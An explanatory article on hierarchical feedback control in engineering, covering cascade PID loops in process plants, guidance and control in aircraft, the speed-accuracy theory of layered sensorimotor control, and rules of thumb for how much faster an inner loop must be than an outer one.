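# Hierarchical control with separated clocks: fast local controllers, slower supervisors and event-triggered escalation

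## Feedback loops, layers and their response times

A hierarchical control system has several controllers stacked in layers, each slower than the one below it. A fast controller at the bottom holds a few quantities steady, such as a flow, a voltage or the angle of a joint. A slower controller above it sets the target values for those quantities. Chemical plants, aircraft, power grids, robots and many large software services use such stacks. How well a stack works depends a good deal on how much its layers differ in speed and on what passes between them. Most upper layers act at fixed intervals, but in some designs the upper layer runs only when an event triggers it.

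### A heated tank

The smallest unit of any stack is a feedback loop. A sensor measures a quantity, a controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and an actuator changes the process to shrink the difference. Suppose a tank holds 100 kg of water with a setpoint of 60 °C. Cold water at 15 °C runs in at 0.2 kg per second, warm water runs out at the same rate, and steam condensing in a coil supplies about 38 kW of heat, which keeps the contents at 60 °C. A disturbance is anything the controller can't control that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint, such as colder inflow or a drop in steam pressure. Disturbances are the main reason for control. Sigurd Skogestad's *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* defines control as the active use of a process's inputs to counteract disturbances, so that its outputs stay close to their setpoints.

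The simplest continuous controller opens the steam valve in proportion to the error, so it supplies extra heat only while an error remains. If the inflow turns 5 °C colder, the tank needs about 4 kW more heat for as long as the cold lasts. With 4 kW of extra steam per degree of error, the water settles about 0.9 °C too low. The process industry encountered this offset in the 1920s, and operators at first corrected it by hand. "Automatic reset", which engineers now call integral action, replaced the manual correction. The controller adds up the error over time and keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. Adding a term for the error's rate of change gives the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which is still the usual bottom layer in industry.

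Suppose the operator now raises the setpoint by 2 °C. Without a controller, a fixed 1.7 kW of extra heat would eventually warm the water by that amount, but it would take 500 seconds to cover 63% of the way, because the tank holds 500 seconds' worth of inflow. A controller is faster because it opens the valve wide at first, then closes it again as the temperature rises. If the water now covers 63% of the way in 15 seconds, the closed-loop time constant, usually written τ, is 15 seconds. If the response is first-order, the simplest kind, then after a time *t* the temperature has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the step: 63.2% after one time constant, 86.5% after two, 95% after three and 98.2% after four. Engineers generally treat the response as complete after four time constants, which here is one minute. The closed-loop time constant depends on both the process and the controller, and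 within limits the engineer chooses it by tuning.

Unlike a slow response, a delay is a period in which nothing happens. If the thermometer sits two metres down a narrow outlet pipe, the water takes about three seconds to reach it, so every reading is about three seconds out of date. Tuning can speed up a slow response but cannot remove a delay. A controller that makes large corrections before the effect of its last one has arrived will overshoot and may oscillate.

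When another user draws on the boiler, the steam pressure falls, and the same valve opening may pass a fifth less steam, which cuts the tank's heat supply by about 7.5 kW. A temperature controller that moves the valve directly can respond only once the water has begun to cool, and with the figures above the temperature dips by about a quarter of a degree. The usual remedy is cascade control, which adds a second loop. A meter measures the steam flow, a flow controller moves the valve, and the temperature controller sets the flow controller's setpoint. If the flow loop has a time constant of 2 seconds, it restores the steam flow before the heat shortfall exceeds about 15 kJ, and the dip stays under 0.04 °C.

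When the temperature controller changes the steam setpoint, the flow takes a few seconds to follow. Skogestad points out that the inner loop's time constant acts as an effective delay in the outer loop. The inner loop therefore has to be several times faster than the outer one.

### The layers of a process plant

A chemical plant may have thousands of such loops, and the whole plant is organised in the same way, with setpoints passed down from layer to layer. Skogestad's article in the trade magazine Control Global (2011) describes a typical hierarchy of five layers, with time spans from seconds to weeks.

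| Layer | What it sets | Typical time span |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | What the plant makes, and when | Weeks |
| Site-wide optimisation | Targets for the separate units of the site | A day |
| Local (real-time) optimisation | Setpoints for the variables that matter most to profit | An hour |
| Supervisory control | Setpoints for the regulatory controllers | Minutes |
| Regulatory control | Valve positions and other physical inputs | Seconds |

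The regulatory layer consists mostly of PID controllers. It keeps the plant from drifting by holding levels, flows, pressures and temperatures at values that are either constant or supplied by a higher layer. Both of the tank's loops would belong to this layer, so a single layer in the table can contain a fast part and a slower part.

Supervisory control has more varied tasks. It follows the economic setpoints from the optimiser by adjusting the setpoints of the regulatory loops. It also monitors for saturation, which occurs when a valve is fully open or fully closed and its controller cannot move it any further. Finally, it handles changes in the active constraints, the limits at which the plant makes the most money, such as a maximum pressure. Skogestad explains that this last task usually does not require the optimiser, because a sensor can detect that the plant has reached a limit, and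 the supervisory layer then needs only a rule for what to control next.

Real-time optimisation works on money directly. It minimises the cost of feed plus the cost of energy minus the value of the products, each a flow multiplied by a price:

J = p_F F + p_Q Q − p_P P

where F, Q and P are the flows of feed, energy and product. Its output is not a set of valve positions but a set of setpoints, and the choice of which variables should have setpoints matters a great deal. Skogestad's example is a marathon runner who wants the shortest time. A fixed speed is a bad target, since the best attainable speed is exactly what the runner does not know beforehand: set it too high and the runner cannot hold it, set it too low and the time suffers. A fixed heart rate is probably a good one, because the best heart rate changes little when the road turns uphill or the wind gets up. In a plant, a well-chosen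 setpoint can likewise stay close to optimal for some time while conditions change, and the optimiser can afford to be slow.

Each layer can use its own model of the plant. The optimiser typically has a detailed nonlinear model of steady operation. A supervisory layer often uses model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises a plan over a finite horizon and applies only the first step. Its model is usually linear, dynamic and fitted to experiments. The PID controllers need little more than a time constant and a delay. Skogestad argues that, with integral action, any disagreement between these models vanishes once the plant has settled, because the lower layers follow the setpoints they receive. He therefore calls it a misunderstanding when some engineers object that the models contradict one another. His argument depends on the plant settling. A batch process is never at steady state,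 so its optimiser may have to include dynamics.

Real plants also don't always match the table. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Understanding Model Predictive Control* (2016) lists four layers, from field devices such as sensors and valves at the bottom to production control at the top. According to Skogestad, industrial plants usually have no automatic optimisation layer, so people optimise by hand or engineers build optimisation into the control layer. The regulatory and supervisory layers often run on the same computer system with no formal boundary between them.

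### Guidance, navigation and control

Aircraft and spacecraft use the same pattern under other names. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) opens with this example and illustrates it with a diagram from the Apollo missions. Guidance computes a trajectory from the present position to the goal and the nominal changes in velocity needed to fly it. Control moves the actuators, including the ailerons and thrust, to keep the craft stable and on the trajectory. Navigation estimates position and motion from accelerometers, gyroscopes and external signals such as GPS. Both guidance and control use these estimates, so navigation is not a layer between them.

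The layers run at different speeds because they do different work. An aircraft with unstable dynamics quickly leaves its path unless corrected, so the control layer has to run at a high frequency, which leaves time only for simple feedback laws. Guidance has to consider a whole route, which takes much longer to calculate, so it issues commands far less often. Guidance sends a reference trajectory down to control, and control sends back the tracking error, which is the gap between the path requested and the path flown. The reference acts like the steam setpoint in the tank, but it is a path through time rather than a single number.

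Matni and colleagues generalise the example to three layers: decision making, which picks the goal and runs slowest; trajectory planning, which corresponds to guidance; and feedback control, which runs fastest. They reserve the word "feedback" for the bottom layer but add that every layer contains some feedback. A planner that starts each new plan from the craft's measured state also closes a loop, but more slowly.

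### Update rate and response time

A controller can be called "fast" because of its update rate, which is how often it recomputes its output, or its response time, which is how long the controlled quantity takes to reach its target. The closed-loop time constant measures response time.

If the tank's temperature controller recomputes its output 100 times a second, the loop still has a time constant of 15 seconds and takes a minute to settle. The controller makes 6,000 updates in that minute, each closing about 1/1,500 of the remaining gap. Recomputing 1,000 times a second would hardly change the temperature curve, because warming 100 kg of water by 2 °C takes 836 kJ, and a coil with 56 kW of spare power needs about 15 seconds to deliver that much heat.

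*Model Predictive Heuristic Control* (Richalet, Rault and colleagues, 1978), one of the founding papers on predictive control, treats the two quantities as separate settings. It describes a process by its response to a short pulse, sampled at regular intervals. The samples must span the whole response, and Richalet and colleagues commonly use 40 of them, so the controller recomputes some tens of times while the process responds once. The plant's operator chooses how quickly the output should approach its setpoint, using a different parameter.

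A low update rate makes a loop slow, because a controller that runs once a minute can leave a steam failure uncorrected for most of that minute. Updating more often does not guarantee a quick response, though.

Researchers in different fields measure the speed of control layers differently. Matni and colleagues describe layers by their loop rates, or how often each recomputes, whereas Skogestad defines the separation between two layers as the ratio of their closed-loop time constants. These measures can give very different results. Suppose the flow controller on the steam line runs 100 times a second and the temperature controller runs once a second. The steam valve then begins to stick, and the flow loop's time constant grows from 2 seconds to 8. The update rates still differ by a factor of 100, but the temperature loop's time constant of 15 seconds is now less than twice the flow loop's,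 so the loops will start to disturb each other.

### Where the idea came from

Practice came well before theory. The first large continuous plants had one operator at each valve, which soon became impractical. On–off controllers replaced the operators but made the process oscillate, and continuous controllers followed. By the end of the 1930s, the process industry was widely using cascade control. Skogestad ranks it with PID control and ratio control (which keeps two flows in proportion) as one of the field's three main inventions.

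A general account of why systems separate by speed came from economics. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied systems made of tightly connected groups with weak links between them, which they called nearly decomposable. They showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent groups in the short run and like an aggregate system with one variable for each group in the long run.

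*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the example of a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between cubicles inside each room insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room is nearly uniform after several hours, but the whole building takes several days to become so. Once the rooms have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building. A slow upper layer can similarly work with one number for each part of the system and leave the detail to faster controllers.

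Simon was writing about how systems behave, not how to control them. His hierarchies need no superior that gives orders, so a molecule made of atoms counts as a hierarchy. He admitted that near decomposability is a strong condition that very few conceivable systems meet, though he thought it common in nature. He was more tentative about organisations, and reported only a general belief that more senior executives plan further ahead.

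Engineers soon reintroduced the superior unit. In *Two Coordination Principles and Their Application in Large Scale Systems Control*, Mesarović, Macko and Takahara asked how to choose the structure of a control system with several levels. One of their two principles rests on predicting how the subsystems will interact. Mesarović, Macko and colleagues (1970) followed with a book, *Theory of hierarchical, multilevel, systems*. In the engineering literature on such hierarchies, the higher units deal with the slower aspects of the system and make decisions less often.

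Today's layered control of process plants owes much to Richalet and colleagues, whom Skogestad cites for dividing control into layers by time scale. By 1978 they had run their method on a dozen large industrial processes for more than a year. They used a computer to calculate setpoints and could leave the existing PID controllers working underneath. For the experiments they needed to build their models, they added small test signals to the PID setpoints, and found that this carried the least risk and that operators tolerated it more readily.

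## Why two unlike layers can outperform one

Matni and colleagues explain why layers help with the example of a long journey, which usually combines several means of transport. An aircraft is fast but lands only at airports, a bus is slower but stops in more places, and a walker is slowest but can reach any door. A trip that combines all three takes little longer than the flight and still reaches the right door. They call such a combination a diversity-enabled sweet spot.

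Control hardware presents similar trade-offs. Human vision is more accurate than reflexes but slower. The adaptive immune response takes several days longer to start than the innate one but is more specific to the pathogen. A computer's working memory is faster than its disk but holds less. Virtual memory lets a program use both as if they were one store, and *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) gives it as an example of a sweet spot.

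### What delay and coarse commands cost

The mathematical version of the argument comes from Nakahira and colleagues, in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, which appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in the journal PNAS in 2021. Matni and colleagues restate it. The model has a single error x, which the controller tries to hold at zero. At each time step k the error changes as follows:

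x(k+1) = a x(k) + w(k) + u(k)

Here w is a disturbance no larger than 1 in either direction, u is the correction, and a is the factor by which an error grows or shrinks if nothing corrects it. A controller with no limits could set u = −ax − w and keep the error at zero. A real one has two limits. Its corrections arrive T steps after the disturbance, and it can choose among only 2^R different corrections, where R is the number of bits it can send per step. The smallest worst-case error that any controller can then guarantee is

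1 + |a| + … + |a|^(T−1) + |a|^T / (2^R − |a|)

The terms before the fraction are due to delay. The disturbance acts for T steps before the first correction arrives, and by then the effects of earlier disturbances have had time to grow.

The fraction is the error caused by coarse commands. If the error is at most e after one correction, it can reach |a|e + 1 before the next. The 2^R available corrections divide that range into equal parts, so the remaining error is at most (|a|e + 1)/2^R. Setting this equal to e gives e = 1/(2^R − |a|). This error then grows by a factor of |a|^T during the delay. If 2^R is no larger than |a|, errors grow at least as fast as the corrections can shrink them, and no controller can stabilise the system.

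T is the net delay, which is the time the correction takes minus any advance warning of the disturbance. If the warning is at least as long as the correction takes, the delay terms disappear and only 1/(2^R − |a|) remains. With a = 1, four bits and a net delay of four steps, the worst-case error is about 4.1. If the process is unstable, with a = 1.5, the error is about 8.5. With enough warning, it is about 0.07 in both cases.

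A nerve of a given cross-section can hold a few thick fibres, which conduct quickly, or many thin ones, which carry more information but conduct more slowly. Matni and colleagues approximate this trade-off as R = λT_s, where R is the information rate, T_s is the signalling delay and λ depends on the nerve's cross-section. The optic nerve has about a million fibres with a mean diameter of 0.64 micrometres. The vestibular nerve, which carries the balance signals that help steady the eyes when the head moves, has about 20,000 fibres with a mean diameter of 2.88 micrometres.

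### Two pathways compared with one

Now suppose a cyclist has to deal with two disturbances: bumps that arrive without warning, and a winding trail that is visible ahead. A fast pathway L handles the bumps and a slow pathway H handles the trail. If the bumps are at most 1 in size, the trail's changes are at most δ, and a = 1, the formula for the two pathways becomes

T_L + 1/(2^(R_L) − 1) + δ/(2^(R_H) − 1)

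The cyclist sees the trail early enough to make up for the slow pathway's delay, so that pathway can use the extra time to be more accurate.

Suppose the trail's changes are ten times the size of the bumps, and there is enough nerve to carry two bits for each step of delay. A single pathway that uses all of the nerve does best with a delay of two steps. The table compares this with splitting the same nerve into halves.

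| Arrangement | Delay in steps | Bits per step | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pathway | 2 | 4 | 2.73 |
| Two identical pathways | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 4.57 |
| Two unlike pathways | 1 and 8 | 1 and 8 | 2.04 |

Splitting the nerve into two different halves reduces the error if the slow one gets enough warning of the trail, but splitting it into identical halves increases the error. The slow pathway in the last row needs eight steps of warning. With only six, it acts two steps late, and the trail's share of the error rises from 0.04 to about 20. Matni and colleagues make the same point about cycling, where layering fails if the planned path has to change faster than vision can follow.

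Computation time also counts as delay. In the fast pathway, with a = 1, each extra step adds 1 to the worst-case error. In the slow pathway, extra steps add no error until the total delay exceeds the warning time. This is a reason to put long calculations in the layer that gets advance warning and keep the fast layer's calculations simple.

Different layers help only if the tasks differ too. Matni and colleagues prove this for a static problem in which each of two tasks requires certain combinations of the same variables to take certain values. If both tasks use the same combination but need different values, b₁ and b₂, the fairest compromise is halfway between them, which leaves each task with a squared error of (b₁ − b₂)²/4. The total loss is the sum of these amounts over all shared combinations. If the tasks need the same values, the loss is zero and different layers bring no benefit.

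The cycling model is simpler than most engineered control stacks. Its two pathways act in parallel, and their commands add up at the muscles. Neither sends the other a setpoint, so a slow response in one cannot upset the other. The formula leaves out this effect, which can occur in a cascade.

### The steering experiment

Nakahira and colleagues tested the model with a video game, *WheelCon* (Liu, Nakahira and colleagues, 2018). The game imitates riding a mountain bike down a twisting, bumpy trail. A line representing the trail scrolls down the screen, and the player turns a steering wheel to keep a second line on top of it. A motor in the wheel produces the bumps, which the player can feel but not see.

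In the WheelCon version, the player spends 60 seconds on a constant trail with bumps, then 60 seconds on a winding trail without bumps, then 60 seconds on a winding trail with bumps. The third run repeats the bumps and turns of the first two, so the errors are comparable. The motor always pushes at full force, in a direction set at random every 100 milliseconds. Following the trail requires turning the wheel at about 75 degrees per second, and the player can see one second ahead.

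If reflexes handle the bumps and vision handles the trail independently, the error in the third run should equal the sum of the errors in the first two. Nakahira and colleagues tested four subjects and published the three errors as curves. Matni and colleagues report that the combined error correlated with the sum of the separate errors at 0.57, and that a t-test found no significant difference between the two. They conclude that the layers can be analysed separately.

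This is fairly weak support. A correlation of 0.57 means the sum accounts for about a third of the variation in the combined error. With four subjects, a t-test could easily miss a real difference. The test also compares averages, and a steering error that swings to both sides will average close to zero whether or not the layers interfere. The experiment did not include a rider with only one layer, so the claim that two layers do better than one is still supported only by the formula.

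Liu and colleagues also used the game to test the effects of delay and coarse commands separately, and these results follow the theory more closely. They shortened one player's view of the trail in stages. The error stayed about the same until the player could see only 0.3 seconds ahead, then rose roughly linearly. The formula predicts this shape if the player's own delay is about 0.3 seconds. Adding a delay of up to 0.75 seconds between the wheel and the screen also raised the error linearly. When they limited the number of positions or steering speeds, the player improved with each extra bit up to about five.

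A further test with four subjects combined the two limits, so that each bit above five added 0.05 to the delay. The model's predicted error is lowest at five bits (0.032) and about twice as high at four or six. Matni and colleagues consider the model remarkably good at predicting what the players did, given how simple it is.

### A single controller without setpoints

The opposite proposal is to give the whole job to one controller with enough computing power. In process control this is called economic model predictive control. Ordinary model predictive control penalises any distance from the setpoints that an optimiser has chosen. The economic version minimises operating cost directly over its horizon, without setpoints, and so merges the optimisation and supervisory layers of a process plant. It usually still leaves PID loops underneath. Some robot builders make a similar choice when they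 use a single neural network to turn camera images into motor commands.

The best argument for merging two layers is that together they are also a controller. An ideal single controller with the same measurements, a perfect model and unlimited computing time could copy them, so it can never do worse and may do better. Matni and colleagues in effect accept this. They derive their layers from one overall problem by giving each layer its own copy of the shared variables, then relaxing the requirement that the copies agree. The result is easier to solve but only approximates the original problem.

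The approximation can make the heated tank more expensive to run. Suppose the water may be anywhere between 58 and 62 °C, and the price of steam alternates between high and low. A controller that minimises cost would heat the tank to 62 °C while steam is cheap and shut the valve when the price rises. The water would then take about 44 seconds to cool to 58 °C. A controller with a fixed setpoint of 60 °C would buy steam at both prices.

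Skogestad replies that merging the layers gains little unless their time scales overlap. In the tank, the gain depends on how often the price changes. If each price lasts an hour, 44 seconds without steam saves only about 1% of the expensive steam. If each price lasts a minute, it saves about three-quarters. But the temperature loop takes a minute to settle, so an optimiser that sent it a new setpoint every minute would work at almost the same speed as the loop, and separate layers would be a poor design anyway.

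Skogestad's other reply is that separate layers can each keep their own model and objective, as they do in a process plant. A single controller needs one model that is accurate over both seconds and hours, and one objective that weighs everything, including valve wear. He argues that splitting control into simple elements lets engineers design systems for complex processes with limited information. He also admits that the approach needs better theory and design methods, and calls on academic researchers to develop them.

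Computing time is another difficulty because it delays the controller's response. A controller that plans a day ahead in one-second steps must choose 86,400 values for each valve, while an hourly optimiser chooses 24 setpoints and can leave second-by-second control to a PID controller. Engineers can shrink the larger problem by using longer steps later in the plan, but solving it still takes much longer than a PID update. If the tank's steam supply fell by a fifth and a single controller took 30 seconds to produce its next plan, the water would cool by about half a degree. The tank's cascade keeps the drop under 0.04 °C.

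Merging the two layers is most attractive when a process never settles, as in a batch reactor, where the operator loads the ingredients, runs the reaction and empties the vessel. Suppose the wanted product slowly breaks down into waste, and heat speeds up the breakdown more than the main reaction. The best plan is to start hot, while there is little product to lose, and cool the reactor as the product builds up. No constant setpoint can match this plan, and an optimiser that models only steady operation cannot find it.

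Even so, two layers can sometimes control a batch process. The slow layer calculates the whole temperature curve in advance, and the fast layer follows it. A single controller does better when events during the batch change the best curve about as quickly as the fast layer can follow it, provided the single controller can recalculate in time.

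## Two nested loops: how much faster the inner one must be

Skogestad's rule of thumb for cascade control is that the outer loop's closed-loop time constant, τ₁, should be 4 to 10 times the inner loop's, τ₂. The factor of 4 comes from a short calculation. Raising it to as much as 10 mostly adds a margin for changes in the process.

### Where the oscillation stops

Suppose the inner loop moves a flow w towards its setpoint w_s at a rate proportional to the remaining gap:

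τ₂ dw/dt = w_s − w

The flow drives a level or temperature y, in units chosen so that dy/dt = w. The outer controller requests a flow in proportion to its own error, w_s = (y_s − y)/τ₁. If the flow obeyed at once, y would approach its setpoint y_s with time constant τ₁. Because the flow lags behind the request, combining the three relations gives

τ₁τ₂ d²y/dt² + τ₁ dy/dt + y = y_s

Trying solutions of the form e^(st) turns this into τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0. The roots of this equation, which engineers call the poles, determine how the pair of loops moves after a disturbance. With r for the ratio τ₁/τ₂, they are

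s = (−1 ± √(1 − 4/r)) / (2τ₂)

If r is 4 or more, the roots are real and y settles without swinging. If r is smaller, the roots are complex, and y overshoots its setpoint and swings back. The damping ratio measures how strongly a loop suppresses such swings. Here it equals half the square root of r, so it reaches 1, the value at which the swings vanish, when r is 4. With the tank's 2-second flow loop as the inner loop, the formula gives these results:

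| Ratio τ₁/τ₂ | Damping ratio | Overshoot after a setpoint change | Time to settle within 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 16% | 16 s |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4% | 17 s |
| 4 | 1.00 | None | 23 s |
| 10 | 1.58 | None | 72 s |

Raising the ratio from 2 to 4 removes a small overshoot but adds six seconds to the settling time. Raising it from 4 to 10 triples the settling time and, in this model, brings no benefit. The tank's ratio is 7.5. The sticking valve cuts it to 1.9, which would cause an overshoot of about 5%.

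Skogestad also reaches a ratio of 4 by a different argument. A first-order loop has practically settled after four of its time constants, so at this ratio the inner loop has practically settled within one time constant of the outer loop. This argument is looser, because treating the loop as settled at 95% of the step would give a ratio of 3. It also suits an upper layer that sends a new setpoint at intervals better than one that adjusts the setpoint continuously.

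### When the pair becomes unstable

The model above can oscillate, but it can never become unstable. When r is below 4, the real part of both roots is −1/(2τ₂), so the oscillations decay at the same rate however small r is. An outer loop tuned a hundred times faster than the inner one would overshoot by about 85% and still settle.

Real loops are less forgiving because they contain more lags. Suppose the inner loop responds through two lags in a row, each with time constant τ₂. The equation for the poles becomes τ₁s(τ₂s + 1)² + 1 = 0, or, multiplied out,

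τ₁τ₂²s³ + 2τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion is a standard test for stability based on the coefficients. For a cubic with positive coefficients, every motion dies out only if the product of the two middle coefficients exceeds the product of the first and last. That requires 2τ₁²τ₂ > τ₁τ₂², so τ₁/τ₂ must exceed 1/2.

A wave travelling round the loop with a period of about 6.3 times τ₂ shows why. Each lag delays the wave by an eighth of a cycle, and the two lags together halve its height. The outer process accumulates the flow, which adds another quarter of a cycle of delay. The correction therefore arrives half a cycle late and pushes in the same direction as the error. At a ratio of 1/2, the outer controller amplifies the wave just enough to make up for the halving, so the oscillation sustains itself, and if the outer loop is any faster, the oscillation grows.

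The same equation shows that the pair is stable but oscillates at ratios between 1/2 and 6.75, so preventing oscillation takes a ratio more than 13 times the limit for stability. Both figures compare τ₁ with a single lag. The two lags together take 2.15τ₂ to cover 63% of a step, and relative to that time the limits are about 0.23 and 3.1. A ratio of 4 therefore still prevents oscillation if the engineer compares τ₁ with the response time of the whole inner loop.

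Integral action can raise the minimum speed ratio needed for stability. *Sensitivity-Conditioning* (Picallo, Bolognani and Dörfler, 2021) gives an example of two proportional–integral loops with identical gains that are each stable alone but unstable together. Applying the Routh–Hurwitz criterion to this example shows that the pair becomes stable once the inner loop is about 1.3 times as fast as the outer one.

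Picallo and colleagues simulated a power converter with a current loop inside a voltage loop. The converter was unstable when the inner gain was 1.7 times the outer gain. At 3.3 times, it was stable but overshot badly and settled slowly, and at 8.3 times its performance was acceptable. These thresholds do not apply directly to a process plant, because the alternating current couples the two loops in ways that a plain cascade does not.

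For nonlinear systems, engineers usually prove stability with singular perturbation theory, which starts from an infinite ratio and asks how far it can fall.

### Why engineers ask for up to ten

The ratio drifts from its design value as operating conditions change. A drop in steam pressure makes the valve less effective and slows the flow loop. If the tank runs half full, the same heat warms the water twice as fast, and the temperature loop speeds up. Both changes shrink the ratio. If the inner process becomes a third less responsive and the outer process becomes 50% more responsive, the ratio falls by a factor of 2.25. A design ratio of 10 then drops to 4.4, which is still free of oscillation, but a design ratio of 4 drops to 1.8.

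Designers of power converters also commonly use a factor of ten, for a slightly different reason. *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* (Mallik, 2022) explains that a lag ten times faster than the outer loop barely delays the outer loop's signals. The designer can therefore treat the inner loop as perfect. For a wave of angular frequency 1/τ₁, the inner lag shifts the phase by about 6° at a ratio of 10, 14° at 4 and 45° at 1.

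Most published advice falls within this range. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives 3 to 10 as general practice. Greg McMillan, a process engineer with more than 50 years' experience, calls a factor of 4 an "unofficial" rule in Control Global's *Cascade Control Perspective Tips*, but asks for at least 5 in *Five Rules*. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) also gives a minimum of 5, and *Dynamic Modeling, Efficiency Analysis, and Hierarchical Control of Industrial Airborne Pulp Dryers* (2026) uses the same minimum to design a fan-speed loop.

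This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2024 comparison takes its figure from Skogestad, who relies on earlier textbooks. McMillan's column compares the delays and natural response rates of the two processes as well as the closed-loop time constants.

A large ratio makes the top loop very slow when there are many layers, because the ratios multiply. Five layers have four gaps between them, so a factor of 5 at each gap makes the top loop 625 times slower than the bottom one. McMillan describes a chemical reactor with a cascade this deep. Each loop sets the target for the next, from the reactor temperature to the temperature of the surrounding jacket, a flow, a valve position, and finally the travel of a relay inside the valve's positioner. If the relay loop had a time constant of 0.2 seconds, the reactor temperature loop's would be about 50 seconds with factors of 4, two minutes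 with factors of 5, and 33 minutes with factors of 10.

Skogestad's example has four layers separated by factors of 10. If the flow loop at the bottom has a time constant of 10 seconds, the top loop has a time constant of 2.7 hours. If that is too slow, the engineer has to accept smaller ratios or speed up the bottom loop. In the five-layer cascade with factors of 5, reducing the bottom loop's time constant by a tenth of a second reduces the top loop's by about a minute.

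### Tuning from the inside out

Engineers tune the innermost loop first. With the outer controller switched off, they can test the inner loop alone and make it fast. They then close the inner loop and treat it as part of the process that the next controller controls. In Skogestad's method, the outer controller's tuning allows for an extra delay equal to the inner loop's delay plus its time constant. Tuning the outer loop first wastes effort, because every later change to the inner loop alters the process that the engineer tuned the outer controller for.

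For a reactor, Control Global's *Cascade control recommendation tips* (2014) starts with the valve positioners and works up through the flow loop and the jacket temperature to the reactor temperature. If the inner loop cannot be made four times faster than the outer one, it advises users to slow the outer loop until the ratio is 4, or to consider giving up the cascade. For example, controlling the jacket temperature alone is enough in some small bioreactors, where the jacket is about as large as the vessel and the heat from growing cells changes very slowly.

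Careful tuning does not help once the inner loop reaches a physical limit. Suppose a boiler fault limits the tank's coil to 30 kW for ten minutes, while the water needs about 38 kW. The flow controller opens the valve fully, but the temperature controller's integral action keeps adding up the error and raising the steam setpoint even though no more steam is available, a problem called integrator windup.

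By the time the boiler recovers, the water has cooled to about 54 °C, and the accumulated request exceeds the real need by more than 100 kW. The valve therefore stays fully open after the water passes 60 °C. With an integral time of 500 seconds (the setting that determines how quickly the controller accumulates error), the water overshoots by about 4 °C and takes many minutes to return.

An ordinary limit on the temperature controller's output may not prevent this, because that output is a setpoint and the limit that matters is at the valve. The solution is to feed the actual steam flow back to the temperature controller. In the scheme that Skogestad recommends, the temperature controller corrects its integral term towards the actual flow, but only while the valve is at its limit. The rest of the time, a gap between requested and actual flow is the inner loop's normal lag and needs no correction.

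McMillan's version, external reset feedback, keeps the connection active all the time, so the outer controller cannot move the setpoint faster than the inner loop can follow. It also prevents bursts of oscillation when the inner loop is too slow, so it is a useful safeguard where the ratio may fall below 4.

### What simulations have found

In *Quantitative Analysis of Cascade Control* (1956), Franks and Worley compared a cascade with a single controller on an analogue computer, which represents a process with voltages. Their process had five lags in a row. They kept the largest lag in the inner part at 10 seconds and set the largest in the outer part to seven values from 0 to 100 seconds. They scored each response by multiplying the error by the time since the disturbance and adding up the result. Finding the best settings for a single disturbance generally took 40 to 50 runs.

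After a setpoint change, the cascade had no advantage over the single controller when there was no outer lag, scored five times better when the outer and inner lags were equal, and scored three times better when the outer lag was ten times the inner one. For disturbances that entered the inner part of the process, its advantage grew with the ratio of outer to inner lag and reached 2,000 to 1 at a ratio of 10. That figure overstates the practical difference, because the score weights an error about a hundred times as heavily if it lasts ten times as long at the same size. At start-up the cascade made little difference, because both arrangements ran the process at full input most of the time.

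Franks and Worley applied their curves to a reactor with dominant lags of 3.2 minutes in the jacket and 10 minutes in the reactor itself. They predicted that a cascade would handle setpoint changes 3.6 times better and changes in the steam supply 400 times better.

Their best result for setpoint changes, at a ratio of 1, does not contradict the rule of 4. They compared the lags of the process itself, not closed-loop time constants, and equal process lags can still produce well-separated loops. Their study is good evidence of where a cascade helps, but it did not test how far apart the closed-loop time constants must be.

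Vassnes (2024), in *Tuning of cascade control systems*, a master's thesis supervised by Skogestad, tested how much faster the inner loop must be. In the simulations, a controller regulated the level of a tank through a valve. For each outer time constant, Vassnes ran 36 versions of the plant with different gains and delays. The score combined the size of the error with how much the response moved up and down.

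| Plant and variation | Best ratio τ₁/τ₂ |
|---|---|
| Level control, inner gain may fall to a quarter | 5.5 to 14 |
| Level control, inner gain may fall to a tenth | 8 to 19 |
| Outer process that settles by itself, inner gain may fall to a quarter | 2.9 to 8 |

The score worsened steeply when the ratio was too small but only slowly when it was too large, so a larger ratio is the safer choice for an engineer who is unsure. Vassnes concluded that 5 is a better lower bound than 4 but could not establish an upper bound.

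The largest ratios in the thesis are partly due to the outer process. When Vassnes tripled only the outer delay, the best ratio rose from 5.5 to 11 with the same inner loop. The ratio rose because the longer delay slowed the outer loop, not because the inner loop needed to be relatively faster.

Vassnes chose the score's weights so that the best ratio for a plant that never changed would be 1.5, the value given by a standard tuning rule that already allows for the inner loop's lag. When the gains and delays could vary, the best ratio for the same plant rose to 5.5. In this example, therefore, most of the separation protected against changes in the process.

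### Replacing separation with a model

The two loops should need less separation if the outer controller is tuned on a model of the closed inner loop. Skogestad agrees that this is possible, and the outer loop can even be the faster of the two, with a ratio below 1. However, the cascade then loses some of its benefits. Retuning the inner loop means retuning the outer one as well, and changes in the inner process affect the final output instead of staying within the inner loop. Skogestad's alternative for such cases is a single controller that uses both measurements and moves the valve directly.

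Picallo and colleagues keep the two loops but add a term to the inner one. In an ordinary cascade, the inner loop chases a setpoint that keeps moving. They compensate for this movement, which in the simple model above gives

τ₂ dw/dt = w_s − w + τ₂ dw_s/dt

The gap between the flow and its setpoint now shrinks exactly as it would if the setpoint were constant. The poles become −1/τ₁ and −1/τ₂, which are real at any ratio, so even two equally fast loops do not oscillate. The controller can calculate the extra term from a model, without differentiating a noisy measurement. In the converter simulation, the term stabilised the case that had been unstable and improved the other two. Overshoot still fell as the inner loop became faster, so a fast inner loop remained useful.

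The claim that the inner loop need not be faster therefore holds, but only if the model is good and the actuator has power to spare. A moderate modelling error need not be serious. If the extra term is only half its proper size, two equally fast loops in the simple model overshoot by about 3%, compared with 16% without the term.

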